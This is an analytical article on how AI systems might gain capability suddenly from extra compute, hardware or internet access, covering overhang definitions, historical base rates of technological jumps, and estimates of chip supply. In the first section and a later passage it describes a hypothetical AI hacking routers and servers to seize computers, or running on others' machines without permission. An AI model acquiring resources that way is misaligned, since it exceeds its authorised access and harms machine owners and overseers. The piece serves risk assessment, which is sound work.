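# Sudden gains in AI capability from new compute, hardware or internet access, and how to assess them

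## The idea: an AI system that gains power because it gets more to work with

What an AI system can do depends partly on its design and partly on its resources: the number and speed of the chips it runs on, the money its owner can spend, and whether it has internet access. Design and resources usually improve together, but some writers on AI risk have asked what would happen if only the resources improved, and did so quickly. A *resource jump* is a sudden large increase in the computing power, hardware or access available to an AI system whose design stays the same. A *capability gain* is an increase in what a system can do, whatever caused it. People disagree about how large a capability gain a resource jump can produce, and about whether anything faster or more dangerous would follow.

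The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described such a case in 2008, during a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson over how abruptly AI might overtake people, and called it a "resource bonanza". In his example, a moderately sophisticated AI runs on a cluster of a thousand processors. It can still improve itself, but so slowly that it calculates its planned changes will take another fifty years. To get more computers, it examines the machine code of operating systems, routers and the servers that look up internet addresses, and takes over the poorly defended machines it finds. Yudkowsky thought this might need only fairly low-grade reasoning, applied to millions of bytes of code. In a lawful version, the AI finds a service with practically unlimited demand, rents a huge amount of computing power, and uses half of it to pay the bills.

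Yudkowsky explicitly assumes that when the new machines come online, the AI's algorithm stays the same and only its input grows, by a few factors of ten. The effect then depends on how much more output the algorithm gets from the extra input. Yudkowsky expected almost no gain for Cyc, a hand-built database of common-sense knowledge, even on a computer the size of the Moon. For an algorithm somewhere between a brute-force chess program and a human mind, Yudkowsky guessed that 10,000 times the computing power might make improvement ten times as fast. In the story, that would mean going from a thousand processors to ten million, and from fifty years to five. Neither figure is based on measurement, but they show how a very large increase in resources can produce a much smaller gain that still matters.

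### Compute, the frontier and takeoff

In AI, *compute* means computing power, measured in operations or in chips multiplied by time. Training compute is used to build a model. The chips process data and adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well. A training run on 10,000 chips for 100 days uses a million chip-days. Inference compute is used to run the finished model each time someone gives it a task.

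More training compute, with an unchanged method, produces a new and usually stronger model. More inference compute leaves the model as it was but lets it run in more copies or work longer on each problem. Both count as resource jumps because the method, which is what "design" means here, stays the same. *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) draws a related distinction between an AI's level of performance and its speed, and notes that better hardware can raise either while the software stays fixed.

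*Effective compute* is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it:

effective compute = physical compute × software efficiency

If a new training method gets the same result from half the operations, 1,000 chips can do the work that previously took 2,000. This doubles effective compute without adding hardware.

The *frontier* is the set of the most capable AI systems at a given time. A system far behind it could make a large gain and only catch up with what others already have. Because the frontier also moves, whether a gain is sudden should be judged against the usual pace of growth. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) estimate that training compute for frontier models has grown roughly four to six times a year since 2010. At that rate, a fivefold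 increase would be ordinary over a year but sudden if it happened in a month.

*Takeoff* is the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. Sarma and colleagues describe two ways of timing it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, uses clock time: decades or centuries for a slow takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses economic growth, and calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The two measures can give different results, since a system could improve enormously inside a laboratory before it had any effect on the economy. Older writing also uses the term "hard takeoff", which *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* describes as an AI becoming a dominant power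 before people can properly respond. From here on, *rapid takeoff* means one that lasts months or less in clock time.

### More resources or a better design

A resource jump differs from *recursive self-improvement*, the basis of many accounts of rapid takeoff, in which an AI improves the design of AI and the improved version then makes the next improvement. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, list spare computing power and recursive self-improvement as separate reasons why the transition to machine control might be sudden. In the formula for effective compute, a resource jump raises physical compute but does not change software efficiency. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines the reverse case, a *software-driven intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems that can do all of AI research keep accelerating progress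 while the hardware stays constant.

The distinction between gaining resources and self-improvement is less clear in practice. Yudkowsky did not regard seizing a large number of computers as especially recursive, but pointed out that an AI already improving itself would then apply every improvement across far more hardware, and might cross a threshold like the one at which a pile of uranium becomes critical. Better hardware can also lead to better software without a self-improving AI. *Modeling Progress in AI* notes that faster machines let human researchers run more experiments and so find better algorithms sooner. Some writers also define self-improvement more broadly. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis*, include AIs that improve either their hardware or their software, so an AI that designs itself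 faster chips is already self-improving under their definition. The narrower definition is more useful here because a one-off gain and a gain that leads to further gains call for different evidence.

Physical compute can also hold a good design back. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this with a simple condition. A capability that the software could support becomes usable only when

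compute required ≤ compute that the infrastructure supports

In the model's trajectory with a physical headroom of 8, infrastructure stays ahead of the software. With a headroom of 0.75, infrastructure runs short before the system reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human ability across the board), which delays both AGI and superintelligence. A system held back this way seems a natural candidate for a resource jump, since new capacity would release abilities that the software already allows, though the release could well be gradual because the missing power, cooling, networks and buildings can be added only as fast as they are built.

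### When extra resources should worry anyone

Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), gives a condition for what it terms "rapid capability gain". The condition has two parts, and both must hold:

1. The system's methods scale well, so that more computing power makes it noticeably better.
2. The system runs on far less than people could supply, or it understands internet security well enough to obtain much more by itself.

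Either half of part 2 is enough, so an AI with no skill at hacking can meet the condition if its owner is rich. Part 1 rules out a program that plays perfect tic-tac-toe, which gains nothing from a bigger computer because it has already explored the whole game. It also rules out gains on a hard problem whose only good solution is hidden among countless equally bad ones, because extra searching brings no partial progress. Arbital advises that if a system has improved significantly as people added hardware, and could still get many times more, its developers should prepare its safety properties in advance for a stronger system.

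Bostrom's *Superintelligence* supplies the vocabulary for part 2. As the reading guide *Superintelligence 6* summarizes, Bostrom models the growth of a machine's intelligence as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. An overhang is a stock of easy improvements that becomes available around the time a system reaches human level. Recalcitrance is low while that stock lasts, so even constant effort improves the system quickly.

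As Bostrom uses the term, a *hardware overhang* exists if, when human-level software arrives, there is already enough computing power to run vast numbers of copies of it at great speed. More computers would allow more copies, raising what Bostrom calls collective intelligence, and faster computers would make each copy think faster. Bostrom thought it was less straightforward whether extra hardware would also make each copy think *better*.

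A *content overhang* is existing human knowledge that an AI system could absorb quickly but has not yet absorbed. Bostrom illustrates this with a remote descendant of TextRunner, a University of Washington program that extracted simple facts from 500 million web pages. He imagines that the descendant understands what it reads as well as a ten-year-old does but works at machine speed. It thinks faster than any adult but knows much less, so its overall ability is perhaps about human level. Within a few weeks it has mastered the Library of Congress and knows more than any person. The system also needs enough memory to retain what it reads, which Bostrom expected an AI to have.

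Bostrom also mentions a possible algorithm overhang, meaning ready-made improvements to the software's basic methods, but he thought it less likely, and using one would change the system's design. The most common objection to the hardware and content versions is that developers would have used anything so cheap and helpful earlier in development. There is already some sign of this for content. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will have been trained on all the available high-quality public text written by people sometime between 2026 and 2032.

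### What people mean by "compute overhang"

The word "overhang" has changed meaning since Bostrom's book. The blog post *Taboo “compute overhang”* reports that researchers use it in several incompatible ways, and that its author's friends gave different answers when asked what it meant. The post recommends avoiding the term or defining it on every use. To see how much the meanings differ, suppose the world has a million AI chips and its leading laboratory trains its largest model on 20,000 of them.

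**Enough hardware already exists.** Suppose the best possible method could produce human-level AI with 10,000 chips, and the world has a million. The world then has a hundred times the hardware it needs and lacks only the method. This was the most common answer among the friends. The LessWrong wiki entry *Computing overhang* describes a similar situation, in which people use powerful computers poorly because algorithms lag behind. *Taboo “compute overhang”* dismisses this meaning as useless, with good reason. A sufficiently clever method would need very little hardware, so an overhang of this kind nearly always exists, and its size depends on a method nobody has invented.

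**Training runs could quickly grow.** If the laboratory now uses 20,000 chips and could rent another 80,000 within three months, its next run could use 100,000, so the overhang is a factor of five. The post proposes this as the best candidate for a standard definition. An outsider can look for the number, since it depends on what one laboratory uses now and could use, regardless of the global supply.

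**Many copies can run as soon as one exists.** Suppose the finished model needs four chips per copy. On the day training ends, the 20,000 training chips can run 5,000 copies. This case is closest to Bostrom's original sense, and to AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018), which describes a world where the hardware to run many powerful systems exists before the software does. AI Impacts also describes the alternative, in which the software comes first and powerful AI stays rare for a while because the hardware to run each system is still so expensive.

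So the same world can have an overhang of 100, 5 or 5,000, depending on how the term is used. Some papers use it in other ways. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) says the danger is that cheap, abundant hardware would let small teams build a superintelligence and, in the worst case, let anyone build one on a personal computer. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* splits the overhang into unused investment, unused hardware efficiency and unused software efficiency, and claims that reducing one increases the others.

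The confusion affects policy. Some people worried about AI have argued for building it as fast as possible, on the theory that the smartest systems would then occupy most of the world's chips and leave no large reserve for a sudden expansion. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, rejects this argument, partly because an AI filling much of the world's hardware might still discover algorithms and chip designs that soon make thousands of fast copies possible. Another reason is that if building the AI takes all the computing power, that hardware becomes available when training ends. Racing can therefore reduce one kind of overhang while increasing another. When the imaginary laboratory moves its training from 20,000 chips to 100,000, it uses up its fivefold room to grow but raises the number of copies its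 cluster can run from 5,000 to 25,000, provided the new model still needs four chips per copy.

From here on, *compute overhang* means how much someone could quickly increase the compute that an AI system uses. This extends the training-run meaning to cover inference. For example, a finished model that runs on 2,000 chips and could run on 20,000 next month has a tenfold compute overhang.

### Three routes to a sudden gain

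The simplest way for an AI system to gain power is to get **more or better hardware**. If a task splits into independent pieces, ten times as many chips can finish it in close to a tenth of the time. But only a faster chip helps when each step has to wait for the one before.

Another possibility is that **a large company adopts a small company's method**. The inventors show that the method works on a modest budget, then sell the company, change jobs or publish, and a company with a hundred times as many chips uses the same method. Bostrom expected something similar if human-level AI took the world by surprise. He thought a small research project would suddenly attract intense effort from everywhere, though some of that effort might go to competing projects. Such a method has more room to grow if its inventors used little compute.

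The last route is **internet access**. It gives a system material to read, as in Bostrom's library story, along with tools, services and people to deal with. The system may also use it to get money or computers, as the AI in Yudkowsky's story does. Because internet access can lead to extra hardware, an assessor who estimates the two gains separately and adds them may count the same chips twice.

Someone judging a claim of this kind can ask these questions in order. How often have technologies jumped like this before? How much more of the resource could the system get, and how soon? What could it do with the extra compute, a richer owner or internet access? Would the growth then continue by itself, and could rivals respond? When should somebody test the system again?

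## Setting a starting probability from the history of technology

Before examining a particular AI system, an assessor can ask how often technologies in general have jumped ahead of their past trend. This frequency is a base rate, a starting probability to raise or lower with evidence about that system. Most of the historical evidence comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a long study of sudden advances that its researchers last substantially updated in 2020.

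### Measuring a jump in years of past progress

A jump in ship size and a jump in chess skill have no common unit, so the study converts both into time. It asks how long the same improvement would have taken at the old pace, then subtracts the time that actually passed:

discontinuity in years = (improvement ÷ past progress per year) − years since the last result

In the study's example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. A new development now takes it to 800. That 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate, but it took only five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

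Chess provides a smaller, real case. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reports that the rating of the best chess program had been rising steadily, then jumped in 2007 by a bit over five years' worth of progress. *Historic trends in chess AI*, in which AI Impacts measured the trend again, dates the jump to 2008 and puts it at four years.

Part of that jump came from new hardware. The ratings come from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against each other on standard computers. Around that time it moved some programs from a 1.2 GHz machine with 256 MB of memory to a 2.4 GHz machine with 2 GB, and the average program on the list gained 120 points. But a much stronger version of Rybka took the lead at the same time, and other rating lists recorded a large jump without changing their hardware. The top rating alone therefore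 doesn't show how much of the jump came from the new computers.

### How often large jumps have happened

In its earlier review, AI Impacts judged that single advances worth more than about ten years of progress were rare, and had confirmed around five. It left out measures that start from zero, on which trivial events count as huge jumps. The first scooter of a new brand, for example, represents infinitely many years of progress in the number of those scooters. The same caution applies to claims that an AI is the first to do a certain task, because there is usually a broader measure on which earlier systems already scored above zero.

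In the larger study, researchers looked for jumps by gathering likely candidates from their own knowledge, online searches and other people's suggestions. They chose measures for which they could find historical data and calculated the discontinuity at every data point. They called a jump "large" if it exceeded 100 years, and "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point broke from it. They found 88 discontinuities of more than ten years in 38 trends, but judged only 20 of them robust. Fourteen of those 20 were also large, and they came from ten events.

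*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the first intercontinental missile, and a superconductor discovered in 1987. Grace concluded that discontinuities were more common than the earlier work had suggested, though still not that common. About a third of the trends had a large, robust one, and the average rate was about one in a thousand per year for each trend.

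That figure is probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps. It describes its results as a loose upper bound. The ten events are also less varied than they look, since four come from closely related records for crossing the Atlantic. The size of a jump also depends heavily on the curve fitted to the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead if ship size was growing linearly or exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if growth was already accelerating toward a limit, as the data on British warships suggest.

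The *Great Eastern* is also the nearest thing on the list to a resource jump. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought it was a good idea. Its cargo holds never filled and it lost money for years, so the jump in size brought no jump in usefulness. Likewise, in the wider data, trends in product features, such as the size of a ship, had an average of 4.6 discontinuities each, while trends close to a product's main purpose had 0.3. The number of chips an AI uses is more like the size of a ship, and its ability to finish useful work is closer to a purpose. An assessor should therefore find a sudden jump in compute easier to believe than an equally sudden jump in capability.

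Only two of the 38 trends, chess and accuracy at labeling images, concern AI. The image trend was very short, and AlexNet, a neural network that won a major contest in 2012, was a few years ahead of it. Both trends had jumps, but of less than ten years.

### What the ten-year threshold means for AI now

Ten years of progress, a modest amount for bridges, is enormous for current AI. A common measure of AI capability is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for the evaluation organization METR, estimates that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. METR's older estimate was seven months. The table shows how many months of progress some increases in time horizon represent at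 each rate.

| Increase in time horizon | Doublings | Trend at 7 months per doubling | Trend at 3.6 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 | 7 months | 3.6 months |
| 8 times | 3 | 21 months | 11 months |
| 100 times | 6.6 | 47 months | 24 months |
| 10 billion times | 33 | 19 years | 10 years |

At today's pace, a ten-year jump would take a model from one-hour tasks to tasks of ten billion hours, or about five million years of full-time work for one person, so assessors don't need a probability for it. A ten-year threshold also misses smaller jumps that matter. If extra hardware took a model from one-day tasks to eight-day tasks within a month, that would be 11 months of trend progress in one month, a discontinuity of about ten months. This is far below the historical study's threshold, but the previous month's test results would be badly out of date.

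So the finding that jumps of ten years' progress are rare is little reassurance about AI. A better threshold is the smallest jump that would change a decision. That might be about a year of progress at the trend rate, or roughly a tenfold increase in time horizon, and the historical rates do not cover jumps that small.

The rate of progress used as a yardstick keeps changing. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, so the November estimate shows no slowdown yet. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as summarized in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), similarly found capabilities advancing about twice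 as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate closely.

When the trend is faster, the same gain equals fewer months of progress. But people do not respond any faster, so an assessor should report the size of a jump both as a multiple and in months.

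### If extra hardware helped so much, someone would have bought it

The main reason to set a low probability is that developers would already have used any cheap way to make an AI much better. AI Impacts argues that developers should already be using very large amounts of hardware by the time AI reaches any given level, and that it would be surprising if they left such an easy gain until the end. Fodor (2018), in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, accuses Bostrom of assuming that researchers would "leave money on the table". Developers would probably run a promising system near the limit of the available hardware throughout its development, rather than spend years perfecting it on primitive machines and then suddenly expand it once it was ready.

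Paul Christiano's version of the argument is based on investors' incentives. Suppose someone can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, half that sum should have bought an AI that could transform the world but not take it over. Somebody would have made that smaller investment because the profits would have been huge, so the larger one would add less than it seemed to. Christiano does not treat this as proof, and according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

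The growth of training compute supports the objection for frontier developers. Sarma and colleagues estimate that this compute increases four- to sixfold a year, as one would expect if developers know that hardware helps and keep buying it. This growth is much weaker evidence about a small company with an unusual method.

A related argument for sudden gains is that many copies of a system can run as soon as its training ends. AI Impacts replies that almost all software works this way. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers, but each copy replaces a player that was only slightly worse. It is hard to see how copying could cause a jump, though it can amplify one that has already happened.

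This reply works if the chips were already running something similar. If a laboratory has 60,000 chips serving its old model and 20,000 training a new one, and then runs the new model on all 80,000, the number of copies rises by a third, assuming that both models need the same number of chips per copy. Each copy is also a little better than before, so the gain is real but limited. If the new model can do valuable work that no earlier model could do at all, the gain from running it on the same 80,000 chips is much more abrupt. In that case, though, the jump comes from the improvement in the model, and the number of copies only multiplies its effect.

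### When useful hardware can go unused

AI Impacts allows one exception to its objection. Developers could not have bought the extra hardware earlier if the chance to benefit from it had only just appeared, for example because of a new algorithm. The resource jump would then follow as people ran the new algorithm on machines they already owned.

Something like this happened with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared them with earlier models on four measures of capability. On three, which mostly cover programming and mathematics, reasoning models brought a one-off jump, followed by improvement two to three times as fast. Developers had started using more inference compute and changed how they trained models at about the same time, so the analysis cannot separate the two causes. The fourth measure,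 which allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. This suggests that a new method can make extra compute worth buying, and that the gain may depend on whether the test lets a model use that compute.

Even a sudden discovery may not make it possible to use idle hardware immediately. Fodor points out that many algorithms gain little from more processors until someone finds an efficient way to split the work between them, which may take a long time. AI Impacts adds that people have invented many simple things without causing large jumps, so anyone who expects a single decisive algorithm needs a reason to think intelligence is different.

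A missing component could have a similar effect. Bostrom imagined an AI with two parts, one of which contributes nothing until it passes a certain level. Supplying that part could suddenly make all the existing hardware more useful. Fodor finds this argument circular, because Bostrom gives no reason to expect the weak part to improve within days.

The same issue came up in 2021, when Yudkowsky and Christiano debated takeoff speeds online. Yudkowsky described an AI that starts working only after its developers learn about a particular training technique. Christiano agreed that this happens to individual projects all the time, but not to the leading ones, which have already found the easy improvements. If he is right, adding a missing component mostly helps systems that are behind, and those systems would catch up with the frontier without passing it.

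Developers may also lack money or fail to recognize what they have built. Yudkowsky's main answer to Christiano relies on this possibility. He argued that a slightly worse AI may well exist before the important one, but its results may not be exciting enough to persuade a board to spend $100 million on scaling it up. Similarly, no system with 95 percent of Bitcoin's ideas handled a tenth of its transactions a year earlier. In this scenario, the precursor gets little funding, and the next version crosses some threshold of usefulness and receives 100 times the compute all at once.

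Yudkowsky also cited AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which broke the earlier trend in Go with only small technical innovations. Christiano replied that single programmers had written the best Go programs until a large laboratory took over, and that even then the jump was equal to only a few years of progress. He expects things to be easier to improve when people have spent little on them. He also expects enormous spending on every relevant technology long before advanced AI becomes dangerous, which would leave no neglected precursor to scale up. His view would move toward Yudkowsky's if research spending went from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year.

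History partly supports Yudkowsky's account. The first transatlantic telegraph cable worked for about a month in 1858, and people celebrated in the streets. The second took eight more years, which Grace attributes mostly to a lack of support. Investors hesitated even though the benefit was public knowledge. Nuclear weapons also fit his account, because by the time scientists understood that they were possible, it was already worth trying to build them on a huge scale, and spending then increased sharply.

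These cases show that valuable opportunities can stay open for years, but not that this is common, since the researchers went looking for unusual events. The disagreement depends on where the important system first appears. The economic objection is strong if the system appears among the well-funded frontier models, but much weaker if it comes from a neglected line of research.

### Modern chess programs on old computers

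Chess can be used to measure how much a better method improves performance on old hardware. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) had Stockfish 8, a strong traditional program that searches through possible moves, play 10,000 matches against slowed-down copies of itself and a series of older programs. He limited how many positions it could search to estimate how well it would play on computers from earlier decades.

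In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue needed a supercomputer with 480 chips built for chess to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Hippke found that the chess program Stockfish 8 would have played at Kasparov's level on an Intel 486, an ordinary desktop processor that went on sale in 1994. The gap between what the hardware allowed and what people achieved with it was at most a little over ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute.

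So hardware can go underused for a decade. But the test favored the old machines by giving them as much memory as a modern computer. Christiano's *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* raises another problem, which is that modern programs may contain knowledge that only large computers could have produced, for example by playing huge numbers of games. The result also may not apply to neural networks, since Hippke found that slow machines weakened a chess program using one considerably more than a conventional one.

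However, the experiment does not refute the economic objection, because IBM did not pass up an available gain. It bought a great deal of hardware but lacked a better algorithm. Better algorithms came gradually, and chess ratings show no jump equal to ten years of progress. A large amount of unused potential leads to a sudden gain only if someone finds most of the missing method at once.

Christiano then asked for the reverse test, running an old program on a new computer, which is closer to a pure resource jump. Hippke first tried Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, but expected it to lose nearly every game, which would make the gap very slow to measure. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) instead compares the 2013 and 2021 versions of Stockfish. Over those eight years, good desktop processors became about eight times as fast at running the program. The old version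 needed 32 times the compute to match the new one. With eight times the compute, it gained 189 rating points, enough to score about 75 percent against itself at the original speed.

The full gap between the two versions was 379 points on one rating list and 631 in the developers' own tests, which exaggerate differences. The gain from eight times the hardware therefore equalled between two and a half and four years of Stockfish's software progress. If someone had made that upgrade overnight, it would have been a clear discontinuity, though well short of ten years of progress. Hippke tested only games of 30 seconds or less.

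### Raising or lowering the starting probability

A starting probability can be roughly estimated from two AI records. Chess had one notable jump between 1984 and 2018, equal to four years of progress at the trend rate, which gives a rate of about 3 percent a year. Epoch AI's data cover about four years and contain one jump, which gives about 25 percent a year, though the analysis does not convert that jump's size into years of progress. Single events cannot support precise rates, but a figure between 3 and 25 percent a year is reasonable for a jump worth about a year of progress happening somewhere in AI. The probability that one particular system gains that much from extra resources alone should be well below that figure, because the jump could happen in another system or come from a better design.

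Suppose an assessor starts with a 5 percent probability of a jump, which is odds of 1 to 19, and then learns that the system uses a method only months old. The method's inventors had little money, each earlier addition of hardware brought a clear improvement, and no large laboratory has tried the method yet. If the assessor thinks these facts together are three times as likely when a jump is coming as when it is not, the odds become 3 to 19, or about 14 percent. If instead a rich laboratory has been running the system near its hardware limit for a year, with several rivals close behind, the assessor might divide the original odds by three, which leaves a probability below 2 percent.

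The probability should also rise after a jump. In the historical study, 15 of the 38 trends changed their growth rate sharply at least once, and in 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but reasoning models also showed a jump followed by a steeper trend.

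## Estimating how much extra compute could be had, and how fast

After setting a starting probability, an assessor needs to estimate the system's compute overhang, which is easiest to express as a multiple:

largest multiple = compute the system could soon use ÷ compute it uses now

Companies rarely publish either number, but outside estimates are now good enough to show which multiples are plausible.

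### How much AI compute exists and who uses it

AI chips vary widely in speed, so the research group Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, named after a common Nvidia chip. Its *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) weights each chip by its peak speed. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Chip numbers in this section use that unit, except in invented examples.

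Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025, and that the world's stock tripled during that year. Some of those chips had not yet been installed. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running at the end of the year, and if it takes six, about 12 million were.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how many AI chips the five largest American developers were using, whether they owned or rented them.

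| Developer | Chips used, December 2025 | 90 percent range | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

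Together they used about 6 million chips, probably less than half of those running. The rest did things like recommending posts and advertisements, running openly available language models, and generating images.

These figures give an upper bound on how much compute a leading developer could gain. If OpenAI had obtained every running AI chip in the world at the end of 2025, its compute would have grown about ninefold. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and at that pace it would grow ninefold in 19 months anyway.

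The ceiling is also falling, because the leading companies' compute is growing faster than the world's total. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20 percent of the world's AI compute, and their compute quadruples every year while the total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80 percent within five. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's supply of chips.

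### Moving chips from customers to research

A developer can get extra research compute most quickly by diverting what it uses to serve customers, since those chips are already running. Epoch AI reports that in 2025 OpenAI used about half its compute for research and development, including training, and the other half to serve users. Shutting off all its products would have roughly doubled its research compute, which is about six months of its usual growth.

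Other developers may have even less compute to reallocate. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies publish audited figures on how they use their compute. In its example disclosure, 64 percent goes to research that makes models more capable, 19 percent goes to customers, 7 percent sits idle, and most of the remainder goes to safeguards and other research. Such a company could increase the compute it uses for capabilities research by a factor of 1.6 at most, even if it moved all its other compute there.

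Money is the obvious limit on moving all the chips that serve customers to research. OpenAI serves around a billion people, and both it and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so they would lose the income from customers while still paying for the chips. Moving half of those chips seems more realistic for more than a short time. If a company splits its chips evenly between customers and research, that would raise its research compute by only half.

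The compute for a single training run can grow by a larger factor than research compute as a whole. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into experiments and other research rather than final training runs. Suppose a company with OpenAI's 1.74 million chips spends half of them on research, and its largest run gets a tenth of that half, or 87,000 chips. If the company then gave that run all its chips, the run's compute would grow twentyfold, while total research compute would only double.

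But the chips are spread across several sites. In Epoch AI's data, the largest site that OpenAI used at the end of 2025 was Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Atlanta, with about 370,000 chips. A training run confined to that site could grow about fourfold. To go further, OpenAI would have to split the work between distant buildings. An assessor should therefore say whether a multiple refers to one training run, to all of a company's research, or to the finished model that customers use.

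### Renting, buying and building

Renting chips takes longer than moving them within a company, but it can be quick when the chips are already running for someone else. In spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data center in Memphis with about 300,000 chips, and part of its neighbor Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 added only about a quarter to the compute Anthropic had used at the end of 2025, whereas a startup with 3,000 chips would have grown a hundredfold by renting the same building.

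The startup would have trouble paying, though. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, when it was using roughly a million chips on average. That is about $16,000 per chip per year. At that price, 3,000 chips would cost $48 million a year and 300,000 would cost $4.8 billion. A small customer in a hurry would probably pay more, since hourly prices rose about 30 percent in early 2026 as the leading laboratories competed for supply.

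Ownership is also concentrated, so a few companies can decide who gets a very large block of chips at short notice. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the US has about nine times as much AI compute as China, so a developer restricted to Chinese data centers could get much less.

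Buying new chips adds an installation delay. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that it took about three months after delivery to start earning money from the hardware. By late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. A buyer who already has a building with power and cooling could expand within about three months if a manufacturer has chips to sell.

The wait is much longer if the data center has yet to be built. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in just under two years, which is extraordinarily fast for construction on this scale. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of one site with about 700,000 chips at $35 billion, or $50,000 per chip. The size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which means it slightly more than triples each year.

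That growth looks steady overall, but each site opens in large blocks. In Epoch AI's timeline, Colossus 2 had no working chips in early September 2025 and about 280,000 by mid-October. SpaceXAI's older site next door had a similar number, so the company roughly doubled its main computing capacity in six weeks. This was a real jump in resources for a frontier developer, but it was hardly a surprise, because Epoch AI follows construction through satellite images and permits, and its record of the site starts in February 2025. An assessor can look up when the next blocks are due to open.

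Someone could also run an AI on other people's machines without permission. This would cost little, but the owners could notice and cut it off, and most of the best chips are in a few companies' data centers.

### Large multiples are for projects that start small

The same arithmetic applies to a project that a large company runs or takes over. If the project already uses some share of the company's compute, the largest multiple by which its compute can grow is one divided by that share. The last column of the table shows how long the same increase would take at OpenAI's recent pace of fourfold growth a year.

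| Share of the company's compute in use now | Largest multiple | Ordinary growth it equals |
|---|---|---|
| 64% | 1.6 | 4 months |
| 50% | 2 | 6 months |
| 10% | 10 | 20 months |
| 1% | 100 | 3 years 4 months |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 5 years |

A company that already spends half its compute on research can at most double that share, but one project can grow much more. If a project used 1,740 chips, a thousandth of OpenAI's total at the end of 2025, OpenAI could increase its compute a hundredfold by giving it a tenth of that total, without buying more chips. Giving it everything would be a thousandfold increase, but no company would do that just because an idea looked promising.

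A claim that an AI will soon get 100 times its current compute is quite believable for a neglected project or a small company's method, but hard to believe for a leading company's main model.

However, the jump is large only for the project. The company's total compute stays the same, and the chips' previous work stops or slows down. The company gains only if the new method uses the chips better than the old one did.

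### Compute that builds up during a pause

After a pause, a leading developer could also have many times the compute used to train its current models. If governments or companies stop large training runs while factories keep making chips, frontier models stay the same size while the available compute grows. People who oppose a pause often argue that it would end in a sudden leap in capability.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* sets out two simple models of what happens after a pause. The developer either catches up to where it would have been or resumes at its old pace. Suppose a company's largest training run normally grows fivefold a year, and the company pauses for two years.

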